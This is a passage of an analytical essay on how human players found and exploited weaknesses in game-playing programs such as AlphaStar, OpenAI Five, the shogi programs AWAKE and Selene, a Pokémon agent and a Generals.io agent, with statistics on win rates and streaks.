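These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. With only 30 games per race, each rating has a standard error of roughly 130 points, so it is uncertain whether AlphaStar was stronger as Protoss or Terran. AlphaStar was not superhuman under these conditions, and many of its 29 losses were probably ordinary defeats by good players.

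Some of the losses did reveal weaknesses. Korzekwa looked at games that players had posted because they believed their opponent was AlphaStar. In these games, the program sometimes trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into a narrow passage to reach one well-placed enemy unit, or stuck with failing tactics. Spectators also noticed that it left gaps between buildings where enemy units could get in, and that it dealt badly with large air forces and long games.

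The Dutch streamer Lowko, who was in the top 2% of players, won one of these games. He found his opponent's behaviour odd near the end, and the recording later showed that it had never used control groups, the shortcuts that strong players rely on to select units. Lowko had not chosen his strategy with a program in mind. He and other winners benefited from AlphaStar's mistakes without trying to cause them, so their games show where an exploit might be but not whether someone could use it reliably.

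### What anonymity hides

Silver said the team wanted a blind experiment to learn how well a pool of human players did against AlphaStar. Blind games suit this purpose because people play as they normally would, but they also make it much harder to develop an exploit. An opponent who doesn't know they are facing a program has no reason to try anti-computer play, and can't study its earlier games or ask for a rematch to test an idea.

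AlphaStar's rating would barely change if only a few players knew an exploit. For example, AlphaStar might normally beat 68% of its opponents, while one player in a hundred knows a plan that beats it in nine games out of ten, even over a long match. Its overall win rate would then be about 67.4%, and a sample of 90 games would include fewer than one such player on average.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar was to exploitation under repeated play. They also report that its chances of winning against stronger and weaker opponents followed the same curve as a human player's. If many people had been using an exploit, weaker players should have beaten AlphaStar more often than the curve predicts, but few of them had a chance to learn one.

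MaNa said in October that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before, according to the *Nature* news article that Scientific American reprinted. Both opinions are plausible given the posted games, but neither man had tested the final version in a long match.

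### BlizzCon and later agents

In November 2019, people at Blizzard's convention, BlizzCon, played against AlphaStar knowing that it was their opponent, as Mamiit reported for Digital Trends. OpenAI had held a similar but larger public trial of its Dota 2 program earlier that year.

The best-known visitor to play AlphaStar was Joona Sotala, or Serral, the 2018 world champion. By a spectator's unofficial account, AlphaStar won four games, two of them very narrowly, and lost one. In the game Serral won, AlphaStar played Terran. It built units suited to stopping an early attack and kept building them after his late-game army had begun to destroy them. This resembles its failure to change its army against MaNa, although Serral may simply have played better.

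Another spectator pointed out that Serral had played without a warm-up or his own equipment, and that a streamer under the same conditions had won seven games and lost three. The spectator thought the streamer had largely figured out how AlphaStar played by the end. That would be the clearest sign of people learning to beat it by playing it repeatedly, but ten games are too few to be sure, because a player with an even chance in each game would win at least seven about 17% of the time.

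Work on StarCraft programs continued after AlphaStar. The *‘AlphaStar’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists two agents from 2020, SCC and TStarBot-X, and a 2023 project called AlphaStar Unplugged. It is unclear whether any professional has had time to study one of these later agents and then play a long series against the same version.

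## Public trials of OpenAI's Dota 2 bots in 2017 and 2019

The AI developer OpenAI twice invited the public to try to beat bots it had built for the video game Dota 2. In August 2017, dozens of visitors to a tournament beat the first bot on the same night that the bot won its match on stage. In April 2019, more than 3,000 teams played against a much stronger bot over a long weekend. Few teams won a game, but one won ten in a row.

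In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Both bases keep sending out creeps, weak computer-controlled soldiers that walk down the lanes and attack any enemy they meet. Players earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items that strengthen their hero. As in StarCraft II, a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the Ancient, usually after about 45 minutes.

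### The one-against-one bot of 2017

The 2017 bot played only a small part of Dota 2. According to Dot Esports, each side had one hero, Shadow Fiend, and fought only in the middle lane. A player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying the first tower. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) says the bot learned entirely through self-play, without tree search or imitation of people.

OpenAI tested the bot on professionals during The International, the game's world championship. The results below come from OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). For comparison, 58% of players were rated below 3,000 and 99.99% were rated below 7,500.

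| Date | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Bot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Blitz | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| August 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| August 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| August 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail, against the August 9 version | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| August 11 | Dendi, on the main stage | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The bot kept training between these matches, so the professionals faced different versions. On August 11, OpenAI announced that the bot had gone undefeated against many top professionals that week. The newest version had not lost, but Pajkatt had already won a game, and Sumail had beaten a day-old version.

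Pajkatt won by buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand stores a charge when an enemy uses an ability within view, and its owner can spend the charges to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight it seemed likely to win, then healed with the wand and other items and won. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never trained against an early wand.

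OpenAI had chosen a few dozen sets of items for the bots to use in training. None included this purchase, so the bot couldn't learn about the wand however many games it played against itself. OpenAI added the purchase to the list and resumed training. By Thursday, Sumail noticed that the bot was attacking from outside its opponent's view, which kept the opponent's wand from gaining a charge under a rule the programmers hadn't known about.

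### How visitors beat the bot

After losing, Dendi wrote that it was surely possible to beat the bot but that he would need many more tries, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Bot Beats Pro Gamers*. OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament play the bot using any method they liked, and by its count they played more than 1,000 games. Valve, Dota 2's maker, offered 50 prizes for beating the bot, and winners had claimed them all by the end of the night, according to htxt.co.za. If OpenAI's total includes these games, people won roughly one in twenty or more. Irpan, who blogged about the project, recalled that the visitors faced an older version than the one that beat the professionals.

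OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three types. One was to lead the bot's creeps away, which took patience but not much fighting skill. The player walked past the bot's outer tower to the place where its creeps appeared and got them to chase. The player repeated this with each new group until dozens of creeps were following them around the map. The player's own creeps then met no resistance in the lane and gradually wore down the bot's tower.

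Another method used two cheap items: an orb of venom, which slows an enemy, and a wind lace, which makes its owner faster. With both, the player could chase down and kill the bot at the start of the game. The player then had a lead in gold and experience and needed only one more kill to win.

Some players rated 6,000 to 7,000 instead killed the bot at the start by landing three to five blasts in quick succession with Shadow Fiend's main attack. The attack hits only at certain distances, so this took excellent aim. This is the least clear exploit of the three, because the same skill also wins games against people. The entertainer SirActionSlacks tried and failed to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, the units that carry items to heroes.

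### Why self-play missed these methods

The item exploits probably worked because of the limited list of purchases, since OpenAI said the remedy would be similar to its fix for the wand. But the list doesn't explain why the bot couldn't deal with someone leading creeps away, because every training game had creeps.

One likely reason is that the bot would rarely have discovered the plan by trial and error. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain that a learning program is unlikely to fully explore a long and specific series of actions if the reward comes only at the end and any departure from the series leaves the program worse off. For example, if a plan takes 100 decisions and an experimenting bot makes each one correctly 90% of the time, it completes the plan about once in 38,000 attempts.

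The incomplete attempts would also have made the bot less likely to try the plan again, because it was rewarded for keeping its health and landing the final blow on creeps as well as for winning. A bot that led enemy creeps around the map would lose health and miss final blows long before a tower fell. If the copies it trained against never used the plan, the bot had no need to learn a defence.

Self-play did teach the bots to counter a trick when a copy happened to find it. Two days after Pajkatt's win, a new version kept losing health at the start of its games. OpenAI considered going back to the older version, then realised the bot was using its low health to bait other bots into attacking. After more training, the bots learned to counter this. For that afternoon's games against Arteezy, the programmers used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest.

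OpenAI moved on to the full five-against-five game, although it could have fixed the visitors' exploits one at a time. It noted that such tactics would be normal play in the full game, so a bot would have to handle strange situations it had never seen.

### OpenAI Five and its training

The new bot, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. It lost both of its games against top players at The International in August 2018. By April 2019 it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself, according to OpenAI (2019).

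OpenAI made the training games much more varied than in 2017. Heroes started with randomly altered health, speed, gold and other attributes. The program also removed items from its standard purchases at random and added others that people often bought for the same hero, which addressed the gap Pajkatt had found. Berner and colleagues say these item changes were the only part of the system that used data from human games.

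The bot played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies it had abandoned. Each older version i had a score q, and the system picked it with a probability proportional to e^q. When the current bot beat that version, the score fell:

new q = old q − 0.01 / (N × p)

Here N is the number of older versions and p is the probability of picking this one. For a version with an average chance of being picked, p was 1/N, so a loss lowered its score by 0.01 and made the system about 1% less likely to pick it again. A version that won kept its score. The bot therefore played more against opponents it had trouble beating, much as AlphaStar did. But all these opponents were earlier versions of itself, and OpenAI trained no separate exploiters to look for weaknesses.

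Programmers had written fixed rules for buying items, choosing which abilities to improve and moving the courier, so the network did not control these actions. The bot used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the match rules banned items that let one player control several units.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OG's players thought they had seen the bots struggle with early ambushes and with randomness, and they picked heroes to exploit both weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. Afterwards OG's captain, N0tail, said the team would certainly win at least one game out of five if they kept playing, and would win very reliably if they could play 50. Irpan, who quoted the interview, expected someone to find a trick to beat the bots once the public had access.

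### The Arena of April 2019

OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to everyone from 6 p.m. on Thursday, April 18, to midnight on Sunday, April 21, about 78 hours. OpenAI said it wanted to find out to what extent people could exploit the bot or reliably beat it. Players could also team up with the bots in a cooperative mode, but the results below exclude those games.

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. Twenty-nine of the teams won a total of 42 games, or 0.58%. The bot's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, some before play began because they didn't like the choice of heroes. A few others may have ended because of technical problems.

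GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* lists 4,075 wins for the bot. That is exactly its total wins minus the abandoned games, but the 99.4% in the headline counts those games as wins. Among completed games, the bot won 99.0% and humans won 1.0%. The 1.0% slightly overstates humans' chances, since most teams that left were probably losing.

Press reports also disagree about how many teams beat the bots and how often teams won in a row. Player.One and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* give different numbers of winning teams, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) gives a different account of the winning streaks.

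| Source | Winning teams | Winning streaks |
|---|---|---|
| Berner and colleagues | 29 | not given |
| Player.One | 22 | one team won 10 |
| WIN.gg | 42 | two teams won between 3 and 10 |
| GamesBeat | not given | four teams won 2, three won 3, one won 10 |
| Engadget | not given | one team won 10, three others won 3 |

The figure of 42 teams must be a confusion with the 42 wins, because one team won ten games, which leaves only 32 wins for all the others. The figure of 29 teams is the most reliable, since it comes from the people who ran the trial and had time to check their records.

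It also rules out some of the reported streaks. If 29 teams each won at least once, 13 further wins remain, and the ten-win team accounts for nine of them. The other four are too few for three more teams to have won three games each, which would take six. One combination that works is one team with ten wins, one with three, two with two and 25 with one. It also fits WIN.gg's two long streaks and GamesBeat's four teams with at least two wins in a row. This combination is a reconstruction, but every outlet that describes the streaks in detail reports the ten-win streak.

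Most of the winners were very good players. GamesBeat counts 115 winners, with an average rating of 6,500. Twenty-nine full teams would have 145 places, so some people may have won with more than one team. ONE Esports reports that the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional Thai team, though some people accused its players of cheating.

That first win came in game 459, more than six hours after the Arena opened. If humans had won 0.58% of games from the start, the chance of waiting that long for a win would have been about 7%. By WIN.gg's count, three teams had beaten the bot after 1,000 games. These figures are weak evidence that people improved during the weekend, because there were few wins and the strongest teams may have arrived later.

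### Split-pushing

The leader of the team with the streak used the name "ainodehna", according to Player.One. ONE Esports gives the fullest account of the team's plan, a form of split-pushing. The players spread across the lanes and helped their creeps advance in several places at once, while avoiding battles between the two full teams.

If all five bots went to stop an attack in one lane, the creeps in the other lanes could reach the bots' towers. If the bots split up, they gave up the large group fights they relied on heavily. They were dangerous in these fights because they coordinated well and reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple reaction test. Split-pushing let the humans avoid this strength, just as chess players had closed the position against programs that calculated better.

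The bots could still respond by attacking the human base. To prevent this, the players killed the bots' creeps far from the base, a tactic known as creep cutting. Dota 2 makes a base's buildings much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are nearby, so that heroes can't sneak in and win at once. Keeping the creeps away let the humans hold their base without having to win a battle there.

The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and leave before the bots could catch them. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had cleared a way to the Ancient, they destroyed it too quickly for the bots to protect it.

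Berner and colleagues describe habits the bot showed during training that help explain why this worked. Early versions favoured big fights over collecting resources, and fell far behind when opponents avoided fighting. At one stage the bots tended to gather all five heroes in a single lane and fight whoever came, giving up the gold in the other lanes. The programmers tried assigning heroes to lanes and penalising them for leaving, but this made little difference in a later test.

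The final bot was better at handling opponents who split up. It moved heroes around the map more often than people do and avoided fights when it was behind. But it had learned to handle such opponents mainly by playing against its own older versions, which tended to fight as a group. Those versions were unlikely to spend most of a game on a coordinated plan in which all five heroes avoided fights, cut creeps and attacked buildings.

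Invisibility may have been a problem for more than one reason. OpenAI's demonstration games in June 2018 had excluded it. Players normally reveal invisible heroes with items that they use up, but the bot bought such items according to fixed rules and stopped buying them after a certain point in the game. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the scripted parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he listed invisibility among the things the bot could still learn.

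The bot's method of choosing heroes may also have helped the humans. It had estimated its chance of winning for every possible pair of teams, almost five million combinations, and used these estimates to pick its heroes. The estimates were based on how bots played each hero. If people could use an invisible hero better than the bots did, the bot would have undervalued that hero and been more willing to leave it for them. Berner and colleagues note that people and the bot played Riki, a hero who specialises in invisibility, very differently.

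### Sharing what worked

Players discussed the bot's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, and many streamed their games. WIN.gg reports that OpenAI had switched off learning for the Arena, so everyone faced the same version and teams could repeat whatever had worked. OpenAI continued its main training run until April 22, the day after the Arena closed, but a separate, frozen copy could have played the public during that time.

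People needed far fewer games than the bot to learn something useful. If all 7,257 games had lasted 45 minutes, they would have totaled about seven months of play. OpenAI Five, which averaged 250 years of play a day in training, played that much in less than four minutes.

It is unclear how much the sharing helped. All the other teams together won 32 games out of more than 7,000, or about 0.4%, so if they knew about split-pushing, most couldn't make it work. It needed five players who could coordinate across the map and survive alone against strong opponents. None of the reports gives the timing of the streak. Ten games of 45 minutes take seven and a half hours, and if the streak ended on Sunday evening, other teams had almost no time to copy the strategy.

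### Ten wins in a row

If every team had the average chance of 0.58% in each game, the probability of winning a given ten games would be

0.0058^10 ≈ 4 × 10^−23

or about 4 in 10^23. Using the 1.0% rate from completed games raises this to about 1 in 10^20, which is still practically impossible even with thousands of games in which a streak could begin. The calculation only rules out the idea that all teams had the same small chance. It says nothing about why this team was different, and the Arena was open to both beginners and professionals.

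A team with an even chance in each game would win a given ten in a row with probability 1 in 1,024. A streak is more likely over a longer series, but humans won only 42 games altogether, so teams with an even chance probably played no more than about 84 games between them. The chance of a ten-win streak somewhere in 84 such games is under 4%. To have an even chance of winning ten straight, a team would have to win about 93% of its games.

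Given the bot's record against professionals, the Arena team is unlikely to have won ten games in a row through ordinary strength. Between October 2018 and the match with OG, the bot won all 12 of its games against four professional teams. If those teams had had more than about a 22% chance of winning each game, the chance of their losing all 12 would have been less than 5%. A team with a 22% chance of winning each game would win a given ten in a row about once in 3.8 million tries. The Arena team would have had to be far stronger than these professionals in normal play, or to have found a way to beat the bot that they hadn't.

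An exploit is therefore the best explanation, especially as the team reportedly used the same plan throughout. The evidence is still weaker than a planned experiment would provide, because no one chose the ten games in advance and we don't know how many games the team lost while developing the plan. The description of the plan also comes from a news report rather than an analysis of the recordings, so we can't tell from it which parts were essential. The players might have won nearly as often without invisibility, for example.

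### Brockman's reading of the result

After the Arena, Brockman said the community had worked together to catalogue the bot's weaknesses, but that "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots with hand-written behaviour. He thought this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust.

Taken literally, the statement is probably right. In 2017, one visitor could lead away the creeps and wait for a tower to fall, whereas in 2019 a team needed five skilled players and most of an hour to win a game. Even teams that had won at least once won only 24% of their games, according to GamesBeat. This figure overstates their strength, since a team had to win to be included and it includes the ten-win streak.

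But an exploit doesn't have to be easy. The Arena was mainly meant to test whether people could beat OpenAI Five reliably, and one team apparently could. As with AlphaStar's rating, the overall win rate doesn't show this, because ten losses in 7,257 games lower it by only 0.14 percentage points.

The trial's design also limits what Brockman could conclude from the lack of easier exploits. Teams played just over two games each on average, so most had little chance to test and refine an idea. They had 17 heroes to choose from and, according to Player.One, couldn't ban any from a game. The full game would have given them many more combinations to try, although the bot would have had to train on those too.

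OpenAI had announced before the trial that it was retiring the bot from competition, and turned it off on April 22, so players couldn't try the split-pushing plan again under controlled conditions. Over the following months OpenAI trained a second bot from scratch, which won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues don't report any games between the new bot and a team that used split-pushing. Like OpenAI Five, the new bot had trained against copies of itself, so its wins over OpenAI Five are little evidence that it would have stopped the plan.

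## Shogi, Pokémon and Generals.io programs opened to strong players

Most teams in the Dota 2 Arena played too few games to learn much about the bot. Some players of shogi, Pokémon and the online game Generals.io have spent longer playing against a program that did not change. One shogi player used a known trap to win a game in 21 moves. The leading Generals.io player played the same agent 249 times in two months and won about a quarter of the games.

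### Practising for the Denou-sen

Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess. A captured piece changes sides, and its new owner can later drop it on almost any empty square instead of moving a piece on the board. Most pieces can promote to a stronger form in the three rows furthest from their owner.

The Denou-sen was a series of matches between shogi professionals and programs. The internet company Dwango ran it with help from the Japan Shogi Association, as 矢野 explains in *戦略的状況において事前情報はプレーヤーの行動に影響を及ぼすか* (2017). In March 2013 Shinichi Sato became the first active professional to lose to a program, according to The Japan Times' *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013). The professionals won one game that year, drew one and lost three.

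Hiroyuki Miura, who lost the last of those games, had used standard opening theory rather than anti-computer play. He said afterwards that he would have prepared more urgently if he had known how strong the program was. But it ran on 667 processors, so he could hardly have practised against the same opponent at home.

The 2014 rules let professionals look for weaknesses in the program they would face. Each program ran on a single six-core processor, its developer couldn't change it after the qualifying tournament in November, and the professionals could train against it until the match began in March. Having the exact version matters. In 2007, the champion Akira Watanabe prepared for the program Bonanza by studying its old games, then faced an improved version on a faster computer. He won, but thought he could have lost if the program had defended before attacking.

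Practice didn't help much at first. The professionals lost 4–1 in 2014, then won 3–2 in 2015. That improvement could easily be chance. If their four wins had fallen at random among the ten games, at least three would have come in the second year about 26% of the time. Two rematches also had mixed results. Kohei Funae lost to the program Tsutsukana in April 2013 and beat the same version that December. Tatsuya Sugai lost to Shueso in March 2014 and again in July, although he had eight hours to think instead of five.

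### AWAKE's bishop and Selene's missing move

Two of the 2015 wins are more informative than the totals because we know what went wrong with the programs.

Chikara Akutsu played AWAKE in the last game. Before the match, an amateur had beaten AWAKE in a prize event by leaving a square open near the corner of his own territory. The program dropped a bishop on that square, and the bishop threatened to win material but could not escape. Akutsu set the same trap, and AWAKE dropped its bishop on the same square. The program's developer resigned the game after 21 moves. The game later inspired a feature film, according to JFDB's *Awake*.

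This was probably the horizon effect, since the human needs several quiet moves to surround the bishop. The trap meets the conditions for an exploit because two people of very different strength used it, the first of them an amateur, and the weakness is easy to identify. The two games don't show how often the trap failed, since any games in which AWAKE ignored the open square would not have attracted attention.

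In his win over Selene on March 21, Takuya Nagase captured a pawn with his bishop, giving check, and chose not to promote the bishop. A promoted bishop keeps all its old moves and gains new ones, so players almost always promote. The exceptions arise because shogi forbids giving checkmate by dropping a pawn, and a bishop's range can decide whether such a drop is legal. *ルール通りに動くゲームAIの作成*, a set of lecture slides from Kindai University, shows professionals declining promotion for this reason in 1983 and 2008.

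Selene's list of legal moves left out bishop moves that decline promotion, so the program didn't register the check. It played a silver general instead of protecting its king and immediately lost for breaking the rules. The slides use the game to warn students that this omission is easy to make.

Selene never evaluated Nagase's move, so the finish isn't evidence of how well it played shogi. A programmer could fix the fault by adding the missing moves to its list. AWAKE's fault is harder to fix because it chose a bad move from a correct list, and banning that one drop would leave it open to similar traps. Nagase may have been winning anyway. The following year he took Yoshiharu Habu, the leading player of the previous generation, to the fifth and final game of a title match, according to AFLO Images' *Takuya Nagase 6-dan lost the 5th game of the Kisei Title Match* (2016).

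### A Pokémon agent that strong players worked out

In the official Pokémon tournament format, each player brings a team of six creatures, picks four for the battle and has two on the field at a time. Both players choose their commands at the same time, and luck affects how much damage an attack does. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained programs for this format and tested the best one against three people.

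The Pokémon agent first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It trained with only one team, and it was tested against humans under the same restriction. It won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won games against a player who had qualified for the World Championships, though Angliss and colleagues don't give the score.

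These numbers are too small to show much about the agent's strength, since two wins in five are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. More usefully, the players said they found the agent very strong at first but noticeably weaker in certain situations, and Angliss and colleagues report that strong players can adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. The researchers don't say how many games this takes or how often the players win afterwards, so although there is evidence that players learned something, it is unclear how much.

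The agent did have serious weaknesses to exploit. Angliss and colleagues also trained a separate program to beat the finished agent, which was no longer learning. The new program started as a copy of the one trained only by imitation, which had lost to the finished agent in 96% of games. After three million training steps, it was winning about 100% of its games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the agent's exploitability was close to the maximum of 1. They got the same result against agents trained with 3, 10 and 30 teams.

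If a battle takes about ten decisions, three million steps are about 300,000 battles. People needed far fewer games, but they only had to find a plan that worked often enough. Nobody has compared the trained opponent's methods with the human players', so the two may have exploited different weaknesses.

One weakness appeared without any special training. The agent had the highest rating in the one-team group, but it lost 83 of 100 games to a program trained the same way except that it hadn't first imitated people. That program lost 62 of 100 games to a third, which lost 83 of 100 to the agent. As with KataGo, these results form a loop that a rating can't represent.

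### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

The record for Generals.io is much larger. Two players start on a grid with one base each, called a general, and the first to capture the other's general wins. Territory produces soldiers. Players see only the squares next to their own, but a scoreboard shows both sides' total land and soldiers. Each player gets one move every half-second, so fast clicking matters less than in StarCraft II.

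For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self, while OpenAI Five also trained against older opponents and AlphaStar's league included exploiters. They released to the public an average of the network over roughly its last thousand rounds of training. They suggest that averaging helped it keep skills against kinds of opponents it no longer met.

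The agent played unchanged on the public ladder from April 8 to June 8, 2026, under two account names. It won 877 of 1,069 rated games against people, or 82%, and 110 of 158 against those rated 100 or higher. It finished first in all ten weekly standings. Its record was 189–67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32–18 against shimatetsu, another leading player. These records include a few games played after June 8.

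Eight people each played the program more than 20 times during the two months. The table combines the accounts that each of the top two players confirmed as their own.

| Player | Highest rating | Games | Won by the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 106 | 249 | 65 (26%) |
| Kongbai | 95 | 130 | 18 (14%) |
| shimatetsu | 109 | 42 | 17 (40%) |
| hkjkgh | 97 | 42 | 5 (12%) |
| satsukino | 100 | 32 | 6 (19%) |
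| 0dd | 96 | 31 | 9 (29%) |
| eVen | 93 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| KyIe VaIentine | 100 | 21 | 9 (43%) |

The players with the most games don't stand out, as they should if familiarity had led to an easy exploit. Kongbai played 130 games and won one in seven. People who played the agent at least ten times did win 22% of their games, compared with 9% for everyone else, but these frequent players were mostly stronger to begin with.

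The games after the two months also show no sign that the players were learning. Mithraaaa won two of seven, about the same share as before, and Shimatetsu won one of eight, well down from 40%. Fifteen games can't rule out a modest improvement, but they make a reliable exploit unlikely. If Mithraaaa had found a plan that won 90% of the time and kept using it, the chance of winning two or fewer of seven games would have been less than 1 in 5,000.

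The totals also limit how often Mithraaaa could have used a successful exploit earlier. If the player normally won 20% of games but found a plan that won 90%, they could have used it in only about 22 of the 249 games and still finished with 65 wins.

A trap like Akutsu's is harder to repeat in Generals.io than in shogi. Every shogi game starts from the same position, so a person can try to steer a program into the same sequence of moves. Generals.io creates a new map for each game and hides most of it, so an exploit would have to be a general plan, like split-pushing in Dota 2, that works on many maps.

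### Checking whether regular opponents improved

Straka and colleagues don't analyse whether the agent's regular opponents got better against it, and no one else appears to have done so. It would not be difficult. They released the replays of all 1,147 rated games, including those against other bots, with the times and both players' ratings. An analyst could put each person's games in order and fit

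log-odds of a human win = a + b · log(1 + g) + c · r

where g is the number of games the person has already played against the agent and r is their current rating. Each person gets their own starting level, a. A positive b would mean that people improved with experience of the agent, beyond any general improvement that shows up in r. The analyst should recalculate r from games against other opponents, because beating the agent also raises a player's official rating.

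The model should count games against both of the agent's accounts together, since they ran the same program. It also has to allow for players dropping out. The site chose the opponents, so nobody could ask for a rematch, but frustrated players could stop playing while encouraged ones continued. Comparing each player's early and late games helps, though only Mithraaaa and Kongbai played enough games for a useful individual comparison. Even for Mithraaaa, a rise from 20% in the first half to 32% in the second would be only slightly more than two standard errors.

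If b turned out positive, the replays could show why. An exploit would probably appear as a plan that a player used more and more often and that accounted for most of their later wins. Improvement without such a plan would look more like ordinary learning.

### Whether practice makes a match unfair

AWAKE's game is the strongest argument against giving players the program in advance. A professional who fell for a trap in public would normally avoid it in the next match, but AWAKE had to play with a known weakness because the rules barred repairs. The game therefore tested that rule as much as the program. It was also very short, and an audience that came to see a close contest could fairly complain.

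But a match without practice can be just as one-sided. Developers can train a program on thousands of human games, as Angliss and colleagues did, while the human faces a program they have never played. MaNa thought this unfamiliarity had hurt him most against AlphaStar. Organisers also accept that people need suitable conditions. The professional player 木村 recalls in *人工知能について思うこと* that when the holder of shogi's Meijin title lost to a program, each side had five hours, because three seemed too short and six too tiring for a person.

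When a player has practiced against a program, a match between them is a worse measure of how the program does against unprepared opponents, but a much better test of whether a person can find and use a weakness. A win by the program is also more convincing. For example, the Generals.io agent's lead over Mithraaaa after 249 games is better evidence against an easy exploit than the same win percentage over the first ten games would have been.

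Organisers could meet some of the objections without banning practice. They could test beforehand that a program recognises every legal move, which would have caught Selene's fault. They could also let the developer repair the program, as Libratus's programmers did overnight in poker, then hold a second match and report the two results separately. Finally, they could ask players to record their practice games, which in Akutsu's case would show how often the trap worked against AWAKE.

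## Handicap games, wagers and test positions in Go before 2022

Go programs were so weak in the 1990s that strong amateurs gave them huge head starts to make games interesting. Programs that used random simulated games became much stronger after 2006, and programs with neural networks surpassed the best humans about ten years later. Each new design had its own weaknesses, but few people won repeatedly by exploiting one.

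### The rules of Go

The two players, Black and White, place stones where the lines of the board cross, and the stones never move. Shorter games use a board smaller than the standard 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, then removes the group from the board.

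Most rules forbid filling the last liberty of one's own group unless the move captures something. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is therefore safe, or "alive", because the opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it but can't legally play in either one first. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, and players usually leave it on the board until the end.

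In a ladder, one player chases a stone that has a single liberty left. Its owner extends it to gain a second liberty, and the attacker fills one. This repeats in a zigzag across the board. The attacker captures the chased stones if they reach the edge, but if they meet a friendly stone on the way, they escape and leave the attacker with a trail of weak stones.

In a shape called a ko, the players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so the rules forbid retaking immediately. Before retaking, a player makes a ko threat, a move elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Good players save these threats until they need them.

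Most programs use Chinese-style scoring after both players have passed. Each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point those stones surround. White gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move. Each stone makes up for a difference of about one amateur rank, and handicaps rarely exceed nine stones. From weakest to strongest, the ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan.

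### Giving a program 29 stones

In August 1998 the computer scientist Martin Müller, a 6-dan amateur, gave 29 stones to The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the time, and won by six points. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001) recalls that he scattered stones around the board to look for weaknesses and that the program defended well at first.

Müller then saved a group in the lower left through a ko fight, and by move 85 had reduced the program's group there to one eye. The program played too many moves trying to rescue it and attacking White's loose stones in the centre. Much later Müller cut off another group in the lower right. Its two apparently safe areas for eyes depended on each other, and Müller found a sequence that killed it.

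Müller thought most of the program's moves were reasonable. Its main fault was fighting a stronger player on even terms when it could have given up some stones and kept a huge lead, so its opponent could rely on it to accept unnecessary fights. A safer style might not have been enough, since the professional Janice Kim had beaten another program, HandTalk, after giving it 25 stones. Müller reports in *Computer Go Game Records* that Kim won by only a few points.

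*Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) describes hand-coded programs as typically using several thousand patterns, rules of thumb for recognising eyes, and a narrow, shallow search of the whole board. If a player found a shape that these rules misjudged, the program was likely to misjudge it again in the next game.

Jean-loup Gailly's results suggest how much this could help. In 1995, three young players of about 6-dan strength gave HandTalk 13 stones, and two of them lost. Gailly was 5 kyu, about ten ranks weaker, but in 1998 he gave HandTalk 17 stones and won. Counting one stone per rank, he did about 14 stones better than expected for his rank. Müller also lists wins for him at 12, 13 and 14 stones, the last by 117 points.

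Nick Wedd's website computer-go.info attributes Gailly's success mainly to the many games he had spent studying HandTalk's weaknesses. He played against the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the version that played the young players, and the lists may leave out games he lost. Even so, he probably used one or more exploits by hand, although the records don't identify the weakness involved.

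### Why random games misjudge settled fights

Early Monte Carlo programs judged a position by playing random games from it, called playouts, and estimated each side's chances by the share it won. Programmers added patterns and simple rules to the playouts, such as saving a stone about to be captured, but each move had to take only about a microsecond, which left no time to look ahead.

This caused trouble in capturing races, where two groups that each lack two eyes surround each other and the first to run out of liberties dies. Suppose Black's group has eight liberties and White's has six, with none in common. Black can play elsewhere and still win the race. White then moves first and each side fills one liberty per turn, so Black fills White's last liberty while the black group still has two.

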